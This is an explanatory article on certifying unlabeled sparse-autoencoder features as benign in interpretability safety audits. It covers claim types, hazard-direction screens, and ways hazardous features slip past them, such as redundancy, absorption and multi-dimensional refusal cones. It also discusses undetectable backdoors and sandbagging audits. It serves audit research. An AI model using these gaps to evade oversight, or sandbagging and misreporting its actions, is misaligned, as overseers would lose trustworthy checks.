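# Certifying unlabeled neural network features as benign in a safety audit

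## Features, dictionaries and why many features have no label

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by splitting its internal numbers into parts, called features, that a person can describe. Researchers now extract tens of thousands of features, sometimes millions, from one large language model. Some have an obvious meaning. For example, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Many others have no description that holds up when tested. A safety auditor cannot skip these features, because the auditor has to say whether the model might do certain kinds of harm. Certifying such a feature as benign means claiming that its contribution to a declared list of harms stays under a stated limit, whatever the feature turns out to represent.

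### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At each layer, the token's state is a list of numbers called its activation vector. This list has 4,096 entries in Qwen3-8B, one of the open models that *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) decomposed.

Most neurons, the basic units that each compute one such number, stand for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, meaning its own mixture of neurons, and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space with thousands of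 dimensions has room for a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions. The overlaps cause some interference, which stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once.

A working definition of a feature is a direction in activation space together with a rule for when and how strongly it is active. Whether models are built out of features is less clear. Bricken and colleagues stay agnostic on whether features are fundamental or a convenient description after the fact. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) calls the learned directions "latents" and reserves "feature" for the concepts the model supposedly represents. Most of the literature uses "feature" for both, so readers can easily forget that a list of features is a list of what one method found.

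### How a sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation

The method is usually a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input, and a sparse one has to do it with only a few of its internal units active at a time. Its first half, the encoder, computes how strongly each feature *i* is active on an activation vector x:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, rᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the feature's read direction, the dot product measures how far x points along it, and bᵢ is a bias, usually a small handicap that the feature must overcome before it fires. The second half, the decoder, adds the active features back together:

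x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

Each wᵢ is a write direction, c is a constant vector, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖wᵢ‖. The first term penalises error in the rebuilt activation, the second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Newer designs get sparsity in other ways. The Qwen Team keep only the 50 or 100 largest feature activations on each token, while McDougall and colleagues require each feature to exceed its own threshold.

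In a toy example, x = (2, 1, 2) and the dictionary has four features, one more than x has dimensions. Every bias is −0.2, c is zero, and each feature's read and write directions are the same, though they can differ in real dictionaries.

| Feature | Direction | Direction · x | With bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
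| 3 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.4 | −0.6 | 0 |

Two features fire, and the decoder returns 1.8 × (1, 0, 0) + 2.0 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 1.2, 1.6). The reconstruction error is the remainder, (0.2, −0.2, 0.4). Its squared length is 0.24, just under 3% of the original vector's 9. Real activations are harder to reconstruct. The autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations, using an average of fewer than 300 active features per token.

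The set of features that an autoencoder learns is its dictionary, and dictionaries vary widely in size. Bricken and colleagues trained some with 512 features and others with 131,072, all on the same 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. Open releases are mostly smaller. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) published in December 2025, has dictionaries of 16,000 to a million features for the Gemma 3 models, and those in *Qwen-Scope* have 32,000 to 128,000. Each *Qwen-Scope* dictionary covers only one layer. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, each with a dictionary of about 65,000 features, so a complete inventory at one sparsity setting contains about 2.3 million.

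### How a feature gets its label

Nobody reads 2.3 million features by hand. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed three experts using purpose-built software, who took 45 to 65 seconds on average to judge each feature. At a minute each, one layer of 65,536 features would take 27 weeks of full-time work, and all 36 layers would take about nineteen years.

A second language model proposes a label for the feature from exemplars, which are stretches of text on which the feature is active. Another model, or another copy of the same one, then uses the label to predict whether the feature is active on new text. The label is judged by how accurate these predictions are.

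*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a fairly careful procedure for labeling features. A model reads up to ten of a feature's strongest exemplars, plus five from each quartile of its non-zero activations, and writes a one-sentence description. The description is then tested on up to 50 active and 50 randomly chosen inactive stretches of text from separate articles. A harder test takes its inactive stretches from places where a feature with a similar write direction fires, so a vague description can't pass just by getting the general topic right. Two models from different developers write descriptions, and each tests only the other's.

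Papers score labels in different ways, which makes their figures hard to compare. According to *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), Anthropic's pipeline uses the correlation between predicted and actual activation strengths. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) shows the scorer four active and four inactive contexts, computes the share of active ones that the label matches (r⁺) and the share of inactive ones that it rejects (r⁻), and combines them as 2r⁺r⁻/(r⁺ + r⁻). The choice of score matters for overly broad labels. "English text" might match all eight contexts, which gets 50% under plain accuracy and zero under the combined formula. A label that matches three of the four active contexts and rejects all four inactive ones scores 0.86 under the combined formula.

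### Four ways to lack a label

A feature is unlabeled if it has no description that passes a stated test of this kind. This can happen because nobody wrote a description, because the description scores badly, or because it fits only where the feature fires strongly. The activations also contain structure that never became a feature.

Some features have no label because nobody ran the labelling step. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and left automated labelling to future work. Other papers label only a sample. *Beyond Token Scale* scores 1,000 features per family of autoencoders, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* scores 200 per autoencoder. A dead feature, one that never fires over a large body of text, cannot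 be labelled this way because it supplies no exemplars. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it stayed silent for ten million tokens, and found 2% dead in their smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% (nearly 22 million features) in the largest. Training methods have since improved. The Qwen Team added a loss term to reduce dead features and report a negligible number in almost all their dictionaries. Dead features are probably a shrinking part of the problem, though a feature counted as dead may still fire on text outside the sample.

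Low-scoring labels are much more common, and the best recent count comes from *DECODE*. Kim and colleagues had their three experts independently sort all 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B. The experts classed 45% to 51% of the features as well explained and 43% to 46% as noisy, meaning that the exemplars showed no coherent pattern for a label to capture. In another 5% to 9%, the exemplars had a pattern that the explaining models had missed, such as a shared word fragment or topic.

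The estimate that roughly half of features are unlabeled is uncertain. Each expert gave a final verdict on only 85 to 106 features, and a classifier extended those verdicts to the rest. On a reference set of 233 hard cases, the experts' verdicts scored 0.60 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect, and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. Kim and colleagues also chose the default cut-off on label scores to roughly balance adequate and inadequate explanations. The experts could change it, but such a default must pull the split towards one half. It is safer to conclude that noise outnumbers missed patterns by a wide margin, since all three experts found this independently.

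Some of this noise may come from the autoencoder more than from the model. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares features that tend to reappear when training is repeated with a different random seed with features that do not. The share of labels that predict held-out text perfectly is about 4.5 times larger among the stable features. An auditor still has to account for whatever the unstable features carry, because their contributions are part of the sum that rebuilds the model's activation.

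A label can also describe a feature's strongest activations correctly and its weaker ones incorrectly. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about a thousand activations of each of four features, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the description) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched well, and the match weakened as activation fell. For example, the bridge feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and a feature for transit infrastructure fires weakly on assembly instructions about which through-hole to use. Their possible explanations include that a weak activation expresses low confidence, that other features interfere, and that the label is slightly off. They are not very worried, because the largest activations have the most effect on behaviour. That is reasonable for research into what a feature mostly does, but less reassuring for an auditor who needs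 to know everything it ever does. It is unknown how many features have this problem, since these four were chosen for their simple meanings and cannot be used to estimate a rate for a whole dictionary.

The last gap is the reconstruction error, where there is no feature to label. If a dictionary explains 65% of the variance, 35% of it lies outside every feature on the list. Variance is a crude measure of that remainder. He and colleagues point out that it describes only the activations and ignores how the errors affect the model's later computation, so they also measure how much the model's predictions worsen when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones. A bigger dictionary does not reliably close the gap. At one attention layer of Qwen3-1.7B, their 65,000-feature dictionary explained unusually little of the variance. The Qwen Team also excluded activations of extreme size from training,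 which occur mostly at the first token of a text, because they destabilised the fit.

### Why an audit needs the whole list

An auditor would like to show that a model will *never* do some things, but ordinary testing only measures average behaviour on the inputs that somebody thought to try. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) suggested that a list of every feature would let one make statements of the form "for all features", and so perhaps show that certain kinds of computation do not occur anywhere in the network. The list would also help with dangers that nobody had thought to look for. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) restated the hope that a complete set of features might give "a hook to enumerate over" for claims such as "a model will never lie", though he called the idea vague and highly speculative. People have since raised objections to it that bear on what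 "benign" can mean.

The plan works only if someone can check every entry in the dictionary. If half the entries have no working description, the audit can support a claim only about all *labeled* features, which is much weaker than a claim about all features, and the reconstruction error weakens it further. Templeton and colleagues say that their own set of features is incomplete. The auditor therefore needs to know whether they can establish anything useful about an entry without first finding out what it means.

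Suppose an auditor is examining a model whose activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions, using a dictionary of 65,536 features at one layer, the same shape as the Qwen3-8B dictionaries. One hypothetical feature, F, fires on 1,200 tokens in a sample of 100 million, or about one in 83,000. If 50 features are active on each token, the average feature fires on one token in 1,300, so F is about sixty times rarer than average. It is not dead by the standard of Templeton and colleagues, since it would fire about 120 times in ten million tokens. The auditor has 1,200 exemplars of F, far more than the 20 that Kim and colleagues sampled for each feature in *DECODE*. Language models have proposed several descriptions of F from the auditor's exemplars, but none predicts where F fires much better than chance.

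## What the word benign can claim about a feature

Before testing the hypothetical feature F, the auditor has to decide what "benign" will mean. It could mean that F never contributes to harm, or only that nobody has observed it contributing to harm, and these claims need very different evidence. An auditor who chooses the wording after running the tests will be tempted to use the strongest wording the results seem to allow.

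### Four claims, from strongest to weakest

| Claim | What it says about F | What would prove it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero contribution | F adds nothing to any declared harm, on any input | A proof from the weights that F never fires or cannot affect these outputs | One input on which F makes a declared harm even slightly more likely |
| Worst-case limit | F's contribution stays under a stated limit on every input | A mathematical bound, computed from the weights, that covers every input | One input over the limit |
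| Population limit | F's contribution stays under a stated limit on a declared population of inputs, at a stated confidence | Measurements on a random sample from that population, with a statistical bound | A sample that puts the contribution clearly over the limit |
| Clean test record | Nobody saw F contribute to harm in the tests that the auditor ran | The complete test log | One overlooked failure in the log |

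The claim that a feature contributes nothing to harm is almost certainly false if the feature ever fires. A language model gives every possible next token some probability, and almost anything added to its activations shifts those probabilities a little. On some input, the shift will make a harmful output more likely. Even the Golden Gate Bridge feature would probably fail this standard, since it would help the model write about the bridge for someone planning to attack it. A useful claim must therefore set a limit above zero on the feature's contribution to harm.

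A worst-case limit is closer to the "never" claims that Olah hoped for. A single bad input refutes it, but testing cannot prove it because there are too many possible inputs to try. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token texts.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, that finite experiments can establish a claim about a network's internals only if every network for which the claim is false would give detectably different results. A network that misbehaves only on one untested input gives the same results as a network that never misbehaves. Access to the weights makes the experiments easier to run, but auditors still have to sample prompts because there are too many to test them all.

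The remaining option is a mathematical bound, which would have to account for F's write direction through every later layer, for every possible combination of other active features. Such a bound would probably be too loose to be useful. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, notes that no current interpretability method gives a certified, complete account of what a model computes.

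Certification also faces a theoretical obstacle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can hide a behaviour in two simple kinds of classifier so that no detector with limited computing time can find it, even with full access to the weights and the training data. The proof assumes that the trainer controls the random numbers used in training and that certain mathematical problems are as hard as researchers believe. It does not show that anybody could do this to a large language model.

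The theorem calls into question claims of zero contribution and of a worst-case limit, because an efficient audit that passed honest models and failed tampered ones would be a detector, and no efficient detector exists for these classifiers. A claim of a population limit mostly holds, because the inputs that trigger the hidden behaviour must be vanishingly rare in ordinary data. But it holds only if the declared population excludes inputs from the attacker, who can produce triggering inputs at will.

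A clean test record is easy to establish, but people may misread it as a population limit. He, Wu and colleagues measured how often a similar shortcut fails. In six small language models, they looked for small sets of components that carried out a task on more than a given share of prompts. Accepting any set whose test score exceeded that share meant accepting claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 test prompts, and 16% of the time with 2,000. An auditor who checks 65,536 features faces the same problem, since some harmful ones will have clean records by luck. A population limit is the strongest of the four claims that experiments alone can support.

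### Representing a danger and acting on it

A claim about F's contribution to harm is different from a claim about its subject matter. A model needs some representation of lying to recognise a scam or follow a detective novel. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, power-seeking and biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet, but cautioned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. They did not think the mere existence of these features should change views of how dangerous models are, and were more interested in when the features activate.

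One of their examples shows that a feature's subject matter can be misleading about its effect. They looked for the feature that did most to make Sonnet say it "cannot" help with a request to synthesise methamphetamine. The feature with the largest estimated influence fires on text about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. Here it was helping the model refuse, so removing it because of its alarming subject matter might have made the model more dangerous.

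*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a less clear case. A team examined models without knowing which ones were sandbagging, meaning deliberately performing below their ability. In one sandbagging model, a feature labelled as the assistant acknowledging that its information might be wrong was significantly more active on evaluations than in ordinary chat. The paper treats suspicious features like this as weak evidence that a model is making errors on purpose. That seems right, since the same feature could also be active when a model really is unsure of its answers.

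The opposite mistake matters more for F, because nothing in its exemplars looks dangerous. Exemplars show what makes a feature fire, which depends on its read direction, but any harm depends on what its write direction does in later layers. Bal found five cases in small synthetic models where a feature's exemplars gave no sign of what its write direction could do. Two concepts lay at opposite ends of one direction, and the dictionary had a single feature for both, which fired for only one of them. Ablating that feature did not affect the other concept, but steering backwards along it strongly produced that concept.

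A feature's effects also change with context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) measured what features do to a model's output across many contexts and found that the effects rarely reduce to a single direction. If F did nothing on fifty prompts about cooking, that would be weak evidence about what it does on computer code, so the auditor has to say which inputs the claim covers.

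### Filling in the claim for F

A usable claim states that the feature's contribution to specified hazardous outputs stays under a given limit. It also specifies the model, the layer, the inputs, the effect measure, and the level of confidence. The auditor might write the claim for the hypothetical feature F as follows.

| Part | Entry for F |
|---|---|
| Model | One fixed set of weights |
| Layer | Layer 18, with one fixed dictionary of 65,536 features |
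| Inputs | Ordinary user conversations, at the tokens where F fires, excluding prompts written to attack the model |
| Hazardous outputs | Usable instructions for a biological or chemical weapon; working malware; a false statement to the user about what the model has done |
| Effect measure | The share of those tokens after which the model produces a hazardous output with F intact, but not with F ablated |
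| Limit | 1% |
| Confidence | 95%, meaning that the test would pass a feature over the limit at most 5% of the time |

When F fires in an ordinary conversation, removing it would prevent a listed harm at most 1% of the time. This claim doesn't require a description of F.

The model and dictionary have to stay fixed because F depends on both. Bal advises repeating the causal tests whenever someone retrains the dictionary, and tying each dictionary to the exact version of the model it came from.

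The 100 million tokens in F's sample have to come from the conversations that the claim names. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on text that contained none of the human-and-assistant conversations used to fine-tune Sonnet. An auditor who collected exemplars from text like that would have no random sample of conversations, and so could not give a population limit for them.

The effect measure counts only the harms that F's presence causes. A feature that helps the model refuse would score close to zero, which is correct for this claim, but the auditor should still record any harm that appears when they ablate it. Otherwise someone may later remove the feature because they think it is useless.

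The limit is easy to misread because 1% of F's firings is only about one in 8.3 million tokens. An auditor could quote the per-token figure and sound far more reassuring on the same evidence. Yet if a service processed a billion tokens a day, F could be responsible for about 120 hazardous outputs a day and still be within the limit. To justify a tighter limit, the auditor would need more exemplars, or fewer hazardous ones among those already collected.

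### Harmless parts in a harmful whole

Some critics think no claim about single features can help. Segerie argues in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that listing features and checking each for danger is doomed from the start, because "A feature is not inherently good or bad." The essay compares features to atoms, whose individual dangers are a poor guide to the dangers of the molecules they form. On this view, a model is dangerous because of high-level abilities such as hacking or situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances). Situational awareness includes knowing the date, the model's location and what its users need, and a model without this knowledge would be less useful.

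A related objection is that a model might act on something no feature represents. A chess program that chooses a move after a long search may not store the reason for its choice anywhere. A language model could likewise pursue a harmful goal without a feature for that goal.

Both objections are strong against an auditor who judges features by their meaning but weaker against one who measures their effects, because F's contribution to malware can be measured whether or not F, or any other feature, represents malware. The point about atoms and molecules still needs an answer.

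Suppose the model writes malware only when F and a second hypothetical feature, G, are both active. An auditor who tests each feature only on inputs where the other is inactive will find no effect and pass both, even though the model still writes malware when both are active.

The best reply is to test each feature while the rest of the model runs as usual, which is how the effect measure in F's claim works. On an input where F and G both fire, ablating either one stops the malware, so both fail the test. The auditor does not need to know that G exists to find that F fails.

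This reply depends on having an input where both features fire. If each fires independently on one token in 83,000, both will fire on about one token in 7 billion, and a sample of 100 million tokens will almost certainly contain none. Features that work together probably fire on the same token more often than that, but the auditor cannot assume they do.

Redundancy is a worse problem. If either F or G is enough to produce the malware, then on an input where both fire, the model still produces it after one is ablated. Each feature looks harmless on that input, and only ablating both reveals the effect.

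Testing every pair of features is impractical, since a dictionary of 65,536 features has 2.1 billion pairs. He, Wu and colleagues ruled out every pair of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in several language models. With 56,280 to 165,600 pairs per model, this took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions, or about two per pair. Two were enough because they only had to show that no pair could carry a task 90% of the time, and two failures in a row are strong evidence against that. Showing that a pair causes harm less than 1% of the time, at 95% confidence, takes about 300 trials with no harm. For 2.1 billion pairs, that is more than 600 billion trials, and groups of three or more would still be untested.

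How much this matters depends on how often features interact. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, took the 16 most active features on each prompt, removed hundreds of subsets of them, and checked how well the sum of the separate effects predicted the joint effect. They found some interaction in all 57 settings, though it was often small. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the separate effects typically explained about 98% of the variation. They predicted the results of steering less well. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of feature combinations was 0.59 using separate effects alone, and 0.78 when the prediction included interactions between pairs.

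These results are encouraging for ordinary behaviour, but they provide little evidence about harms. The main tasks were simple ones such as copying text and choosing pronouns, and only the 16 strongest features were included. A harm that needs two rare features together would hardly affect an average over ordinary prompts.

Small contributions can add up even when features don't interact. If 50 features are active on a token and each contributes just under 1%, together they could contribute nearly 50%. An auditor who wants to make a claim about the whole model therefore has to set a limit on the total and ablate features in groups, starting with those that most often fire alongside F.

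## Comparing unlabeled features with known hazard directions

Testing 65,536 features thoroughly would take a long time, so the auditor first runs a quick screen for features that resemble dangers researchers have already located in the model. The auditor collects hazard directions, each tied to a dangerous concept or behaviour, and compares every feature with each of them. With 200 hazard directions, this takes 13.1 million dot products, which a computer finishes in seconds. A close match is a good reason to examine a feature early. The lack of a match, as with the hypothetical feature F, is harder to interpret because a hazardous feature can look unrelated to all the collected directions.

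### Building the library

The simplest way to find a hazard direction is with contrasting prompts. The auditor runs the model on harmful requests and on harmless ones, averages the activation vectors in each set, and subtracts one average from the other. If the two sets differ only in harmfulness, the subtraction cancels most of what they share. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) uses this difference of means as its baseline for the direction that makes a model refuse.

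Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built a deception direction for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 306 true facts. In each pair of prompts, one told the model to be honest and the other to be deceptive, and both continued with the same unfinished statement, such as one about Pluto's reclassification. They used only the activations on the statement because the instruction contains the word "honest" or "deceptive".

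A trained probe is a simple classifier that learns to separate the two sets, and its weights also form a direction. This direction usually differs from the difference of means, even on the same data. Bajwa and Poesio found that probes were better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, while differences of means were better at steering the model towards them. For sycophancy, where the model agrees with a user's false claim, the pattern reversed. The library should therefore hold both directions for each hazard, taken from F's own layer, although some hazards may be hard to detect there. Bajwa and Poesio note that the best layer for steering a behaviour can come well before the best layer for detecting it.

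The library can also include features that already have labels. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,758 safety-related features from five layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, covering pornography, politics, violence and terror. They had a language model rewrite risky queries to remove the dangerous concept and change as little else as possible. For example, a report of a stabbing at a foot spa became a report of a physical altercation. A feature qualified if more than 75% of the queries that activated it were the risky versions and it activated on more than 20% of all the risky queries for that concept.

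An auditor of another model could copy this procedure but would have to find new features, since each model has its own activation space. The 20% rule would probably exclude features as rare as F. The number of safety features found also depends on the dictionary. At one layer, Weng and colleagues found 1,160 in a dictionary with 200 active features per token, and none in a dictionary with 2,000. Their labels are also fairly weak. With the best of the three models that wrote explanations, the correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 0.33, so some of the library's labels may not describe their features accurately.

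### Comparing directions and firing patterns

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The auditor should use its absolute value, since a feature that points away from refusal could be as dangerous as one that points towards malware.

The write direction is the more important one to compare, because it is what F adds to the model's activations, but it is only a moderate guide to meaning. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.42 between the cosine of two features' write directions and the similarity of their written explanations. It also argues that read directions cannot reliably line up with concepts, because each has to keep its feature inactive on almost all inputs. That may be too pessimistic. In *A is for Absorption*,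 Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained 26 probes for the first letter of a word, and for each letter one or two features had read directions that stood out clearly as matches. The auditor can compute both cosines with almost no extra work.

A comparison of directions ignores when the features fire, and Bal points out that a write direction can match perfectly while its feature almost never fires. The auditor therefore also measures co-activation. If f and g are the activations of two features, their co-activation is

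E[fg] / √(E[f²] E[g²])

where E is the average over tokens. It is 0 if the features never fire together and 1 if their activations are always proportional. A probe can take the place of g if the auditor counts scores below some threshold as zero.

This formula can give a strong connection a low score when one feature is much rarer than the other. Suppose a hazard feature fires on 12,000 of the 100 million tokens, and 600 of those are among F's 1,200. If all activations are equally strong, the co-activation is 600/√(1,200 × 12,000), or about 0.16. Yet half of F's firings coincide with the hazard feature's, and chance would produce an overlap of only 0.14 tokens, not 600. The auditor should report the share of F's firings that coincide with the hazard feature's alongside the co-activation.

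Comparing features' write directions can't replace measuring how often they fire together, or the reverse. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two features can have identical write directions and never fire together, or perpendicular write directions and always fire together, even in dictionaries that reconstruct every activation exactly. It also shows that perpendicular write directions can have the same effect on the output. For example, if the later layers respond only to the sum of a vector's first two entries, adding (1, 0) has the same effect as adding (0, 1).

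### The cosine that chance would give

F's largest cosine with any of the 200 hazard directions is 0.04. To judge whether that is high, the auditor can compare it with the cosines between random directions. The squared cosines between one direction and 4,096 mutually perpendicular ones add up to 1, so the average squared cosine between random directions is 1/4,096. The cosines themselves average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), which uses the same baseline to compare texts, derives the full distribution and finds that over 99.7% of random pairs fall within three standard deviations of zero.

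A cosine of 0.04 is 2.6 standard deviations from zero, which a single random pair would reach about 1% of the time. But F is compared with 200 directions, and the probability that at least one of 200 random directions would reach 0.04 is 88%. The largest of 200 random cosines is typically about 0.046, so F's result is slightly lower than expected by chance. Over the whole dictionary, one of the 13.1 million pairs should exceed 0.084 by chance.

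This calculation assumes that directions are spread evenly, but in real models they are not. Suppose every direction in a model has a cosine of 0.3 with one shared direction and is otherwise random. Any two of them will have a cosine of 0.3², or 0.09, on average. That is nearly six standard deviations above zero under the random formula, so an auditor using that formula would flag almost every feature.

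The unevenness varies a lot between models. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports that activations for different images have an average cosine of 0.52 and 0.07 in the image models CLIP and DINOv3, respectively. For language models, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares the space spanned by a cluster of features with the spaces spanned by matching clusters in dictionaries retrained with other random seeds. The overlap is 0.60 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.27 in Pythia-6.9B, compared with 0.31 and 0.03 for random spaces of the same sizes. Some of that overlap probably arises because the retrained dictionaries learn the same things again, so these figures are not a chance level for F, but they do show that directions in a dictionary are far from random.

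The auditor should therefore measure the chance level on the same model. One way is to build 200 harmless directions by the same recipe, for instance by contrasting prompts about cooking with prompts about gardening, and find F's largest cosine with those. If that is also about 0.04, F aligns no more closely with the hazard directions than with harmless ones. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) uses a similar control for attention heads. It measures how well a head's output aligns with the current token's own vector, then subtracts how well it aligns with the vector of a randomly chosen earlier token. This subtraction removes only one source of shared alignment.

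A low cosine is weaker evidence of harmlessness in a large dictionary than in a small one. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares 22 features that each respond to words starting with "a" or with a pair of letters such as "ac". These features are related by construction, but the median cosine between them falls from 0.14 in a dictionary of 32,768 features to 0.008 in one of 131,072.

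### A hazard spread over many features

Suppose the auditor flags every feature whose cosine with a hazard direction h is at least 0.2, far above the random level. Now take 26 perpendicular write directions w₁ to w₂₆, each of length 1, arranged so that

h = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₂₆)/√26

Each of the 26 features has a cosine of 1/√26, or about 0.196, with the hazard direction h, so all 26 pass the screen. Yet if they all fire at a strength of 1/√26 on the same token, their contributions add up to exactly h.

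A lower cut-off would catch this case. If at most 50 features are active on a token and they are perpendicular, their sum can equal h only if at least one has a cosine of 0.141 or more with h. But features need not be perpendicular, and part of h may be enough to cause harm. Lower cut-offs also flag more harmless features.

Adding up the contributions before applying a cut-off is better. For each token, the auditor multiplies each active feature's strength by its cosine with h and sums the results. In the example, each feature contributes 0.196 × 0.196, and the 26 together contribute 1. The auditor can then examine the tokens with the largest totals and the features that contribute to them, even if each feature contributes little.

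This problem is not limited to the artificial example. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) warns that two features with low cosines can jointly activate a later feature that neither resembles. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), a toxicity probe reads a direction in the model's activations that the list of individual features does not recover.

### Splitting and absorption

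Training a larger dictionary often replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate features for commas and question marks with no general punctuation feature. A malware feature might split into narrower ones, such as features for ransomware and keyloggers. Each would match a general malware direction less closely than the original did, and a very narrow one might fire too rarely to get a label.

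Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues studied a feature in Gemma-2-2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" fired there instead, and its write direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. When they ablated the "short" feature, the model largely lost the information that the word begins with S. When they removed the "starts with S" part from its write direction before ablating the feature, the ablation had no significant effect.

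The training objective causes absorption by penalising feature activity. Since "short" always starts with S, one feature that carries both meanings can reconstruct the activation as well as two would, with a lower penalty. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites average absorption rates of up to about 35%, with higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries.

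The "short" feature would have passed the screen. Its cosine with the "starts with S" probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly on "short" and so contributed about as much of that direction. Comparing firing patterns would also have missed it, because the main feature did not fire on that word. A probe still classified "short" as starting with S because it reads the activation directly. An auditor who looks for co-activation should therefore compare F with probes as well as with labeled hazard features, because F could be the absorbed case of some hazard, firing only where the general feature for that hazard does not.

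### Hazards that span several directions

The comparisons so far use one direction per hazard, but some hazards need several. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions that make a model refuse harmless requests when added and answer harmful ones when removed. They found cones of such directions, where a cone is the set of all non-negative combinations of a few perpendicular basis directions. All the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had refusal cones of up to five dimensions, although in smaller models more of the directions sampled from a cone worked poorly as its dimension rose.

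If the library contains only one edge of a five-dimensional cone, a feature along another edge passes because its cosine with the first is zero. A direction through the middle of the cone would work better, since its cosine with every edge is 0.45. The auditor can do better still by comparing F with the whole five-dimensional space, using the square root of the sum of F's squared cosines with the five basis directions. This raises the chance level to about √(5/4,096), or 0.035, so a result of 0.04 would be ordinary here too.

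Even a zero cosine with the whole space would not show that F is benign. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction, yet ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They also found several refusal directions that barely affected each other, and could not rule out others elsewhere in the model.

### How many hazardous features pass

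The screen can find only hazards that someone has put in the library. Weng and colleagues say that *Safe-SAIL* does not yet cover some dangers, including privacy leaks, self-replication and deceptive alignment, where a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. F's declared harms include false statements about what the model has done. A deception direction built from instructions to lie about facts might not detect that kind of lying, so the auditor would need to test it with separate prompts.

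Suppose 1 feature in 10,000 is hazardous. F's dictionary would then contain about 6.6 hazardous features. If the screen catches 80% of them, about 1.3 pass, and the probability that at least one passes is 73%. If it also flags 1% of the harmless features, the auditor has to review 655 false alarms to find about five hazardous features. Across all 36 layers of a model this size, about 47 hazardous features would pass.

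Both rates are assumptions, and the 80% is probably generous. If a quarter of the hazards belong to kinds missing from the library and the screen catches none of those, the overall catch rate falls to 60% and 2.6 hazardous features pass in F's layer. Passing the screen would then reduce the probability that F is hazardous from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 25,000, if F is as easy to catch as the average hazardous feature. A rare feature is probably harder to catch, so the real reduction may be smaller.

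### A reference atlas built from other models

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) propose a screen that separates what a new model shares with previously studied models from what it does not, so that auditors can give more attention to the unshared part. The screen does not start from a list of hazards.

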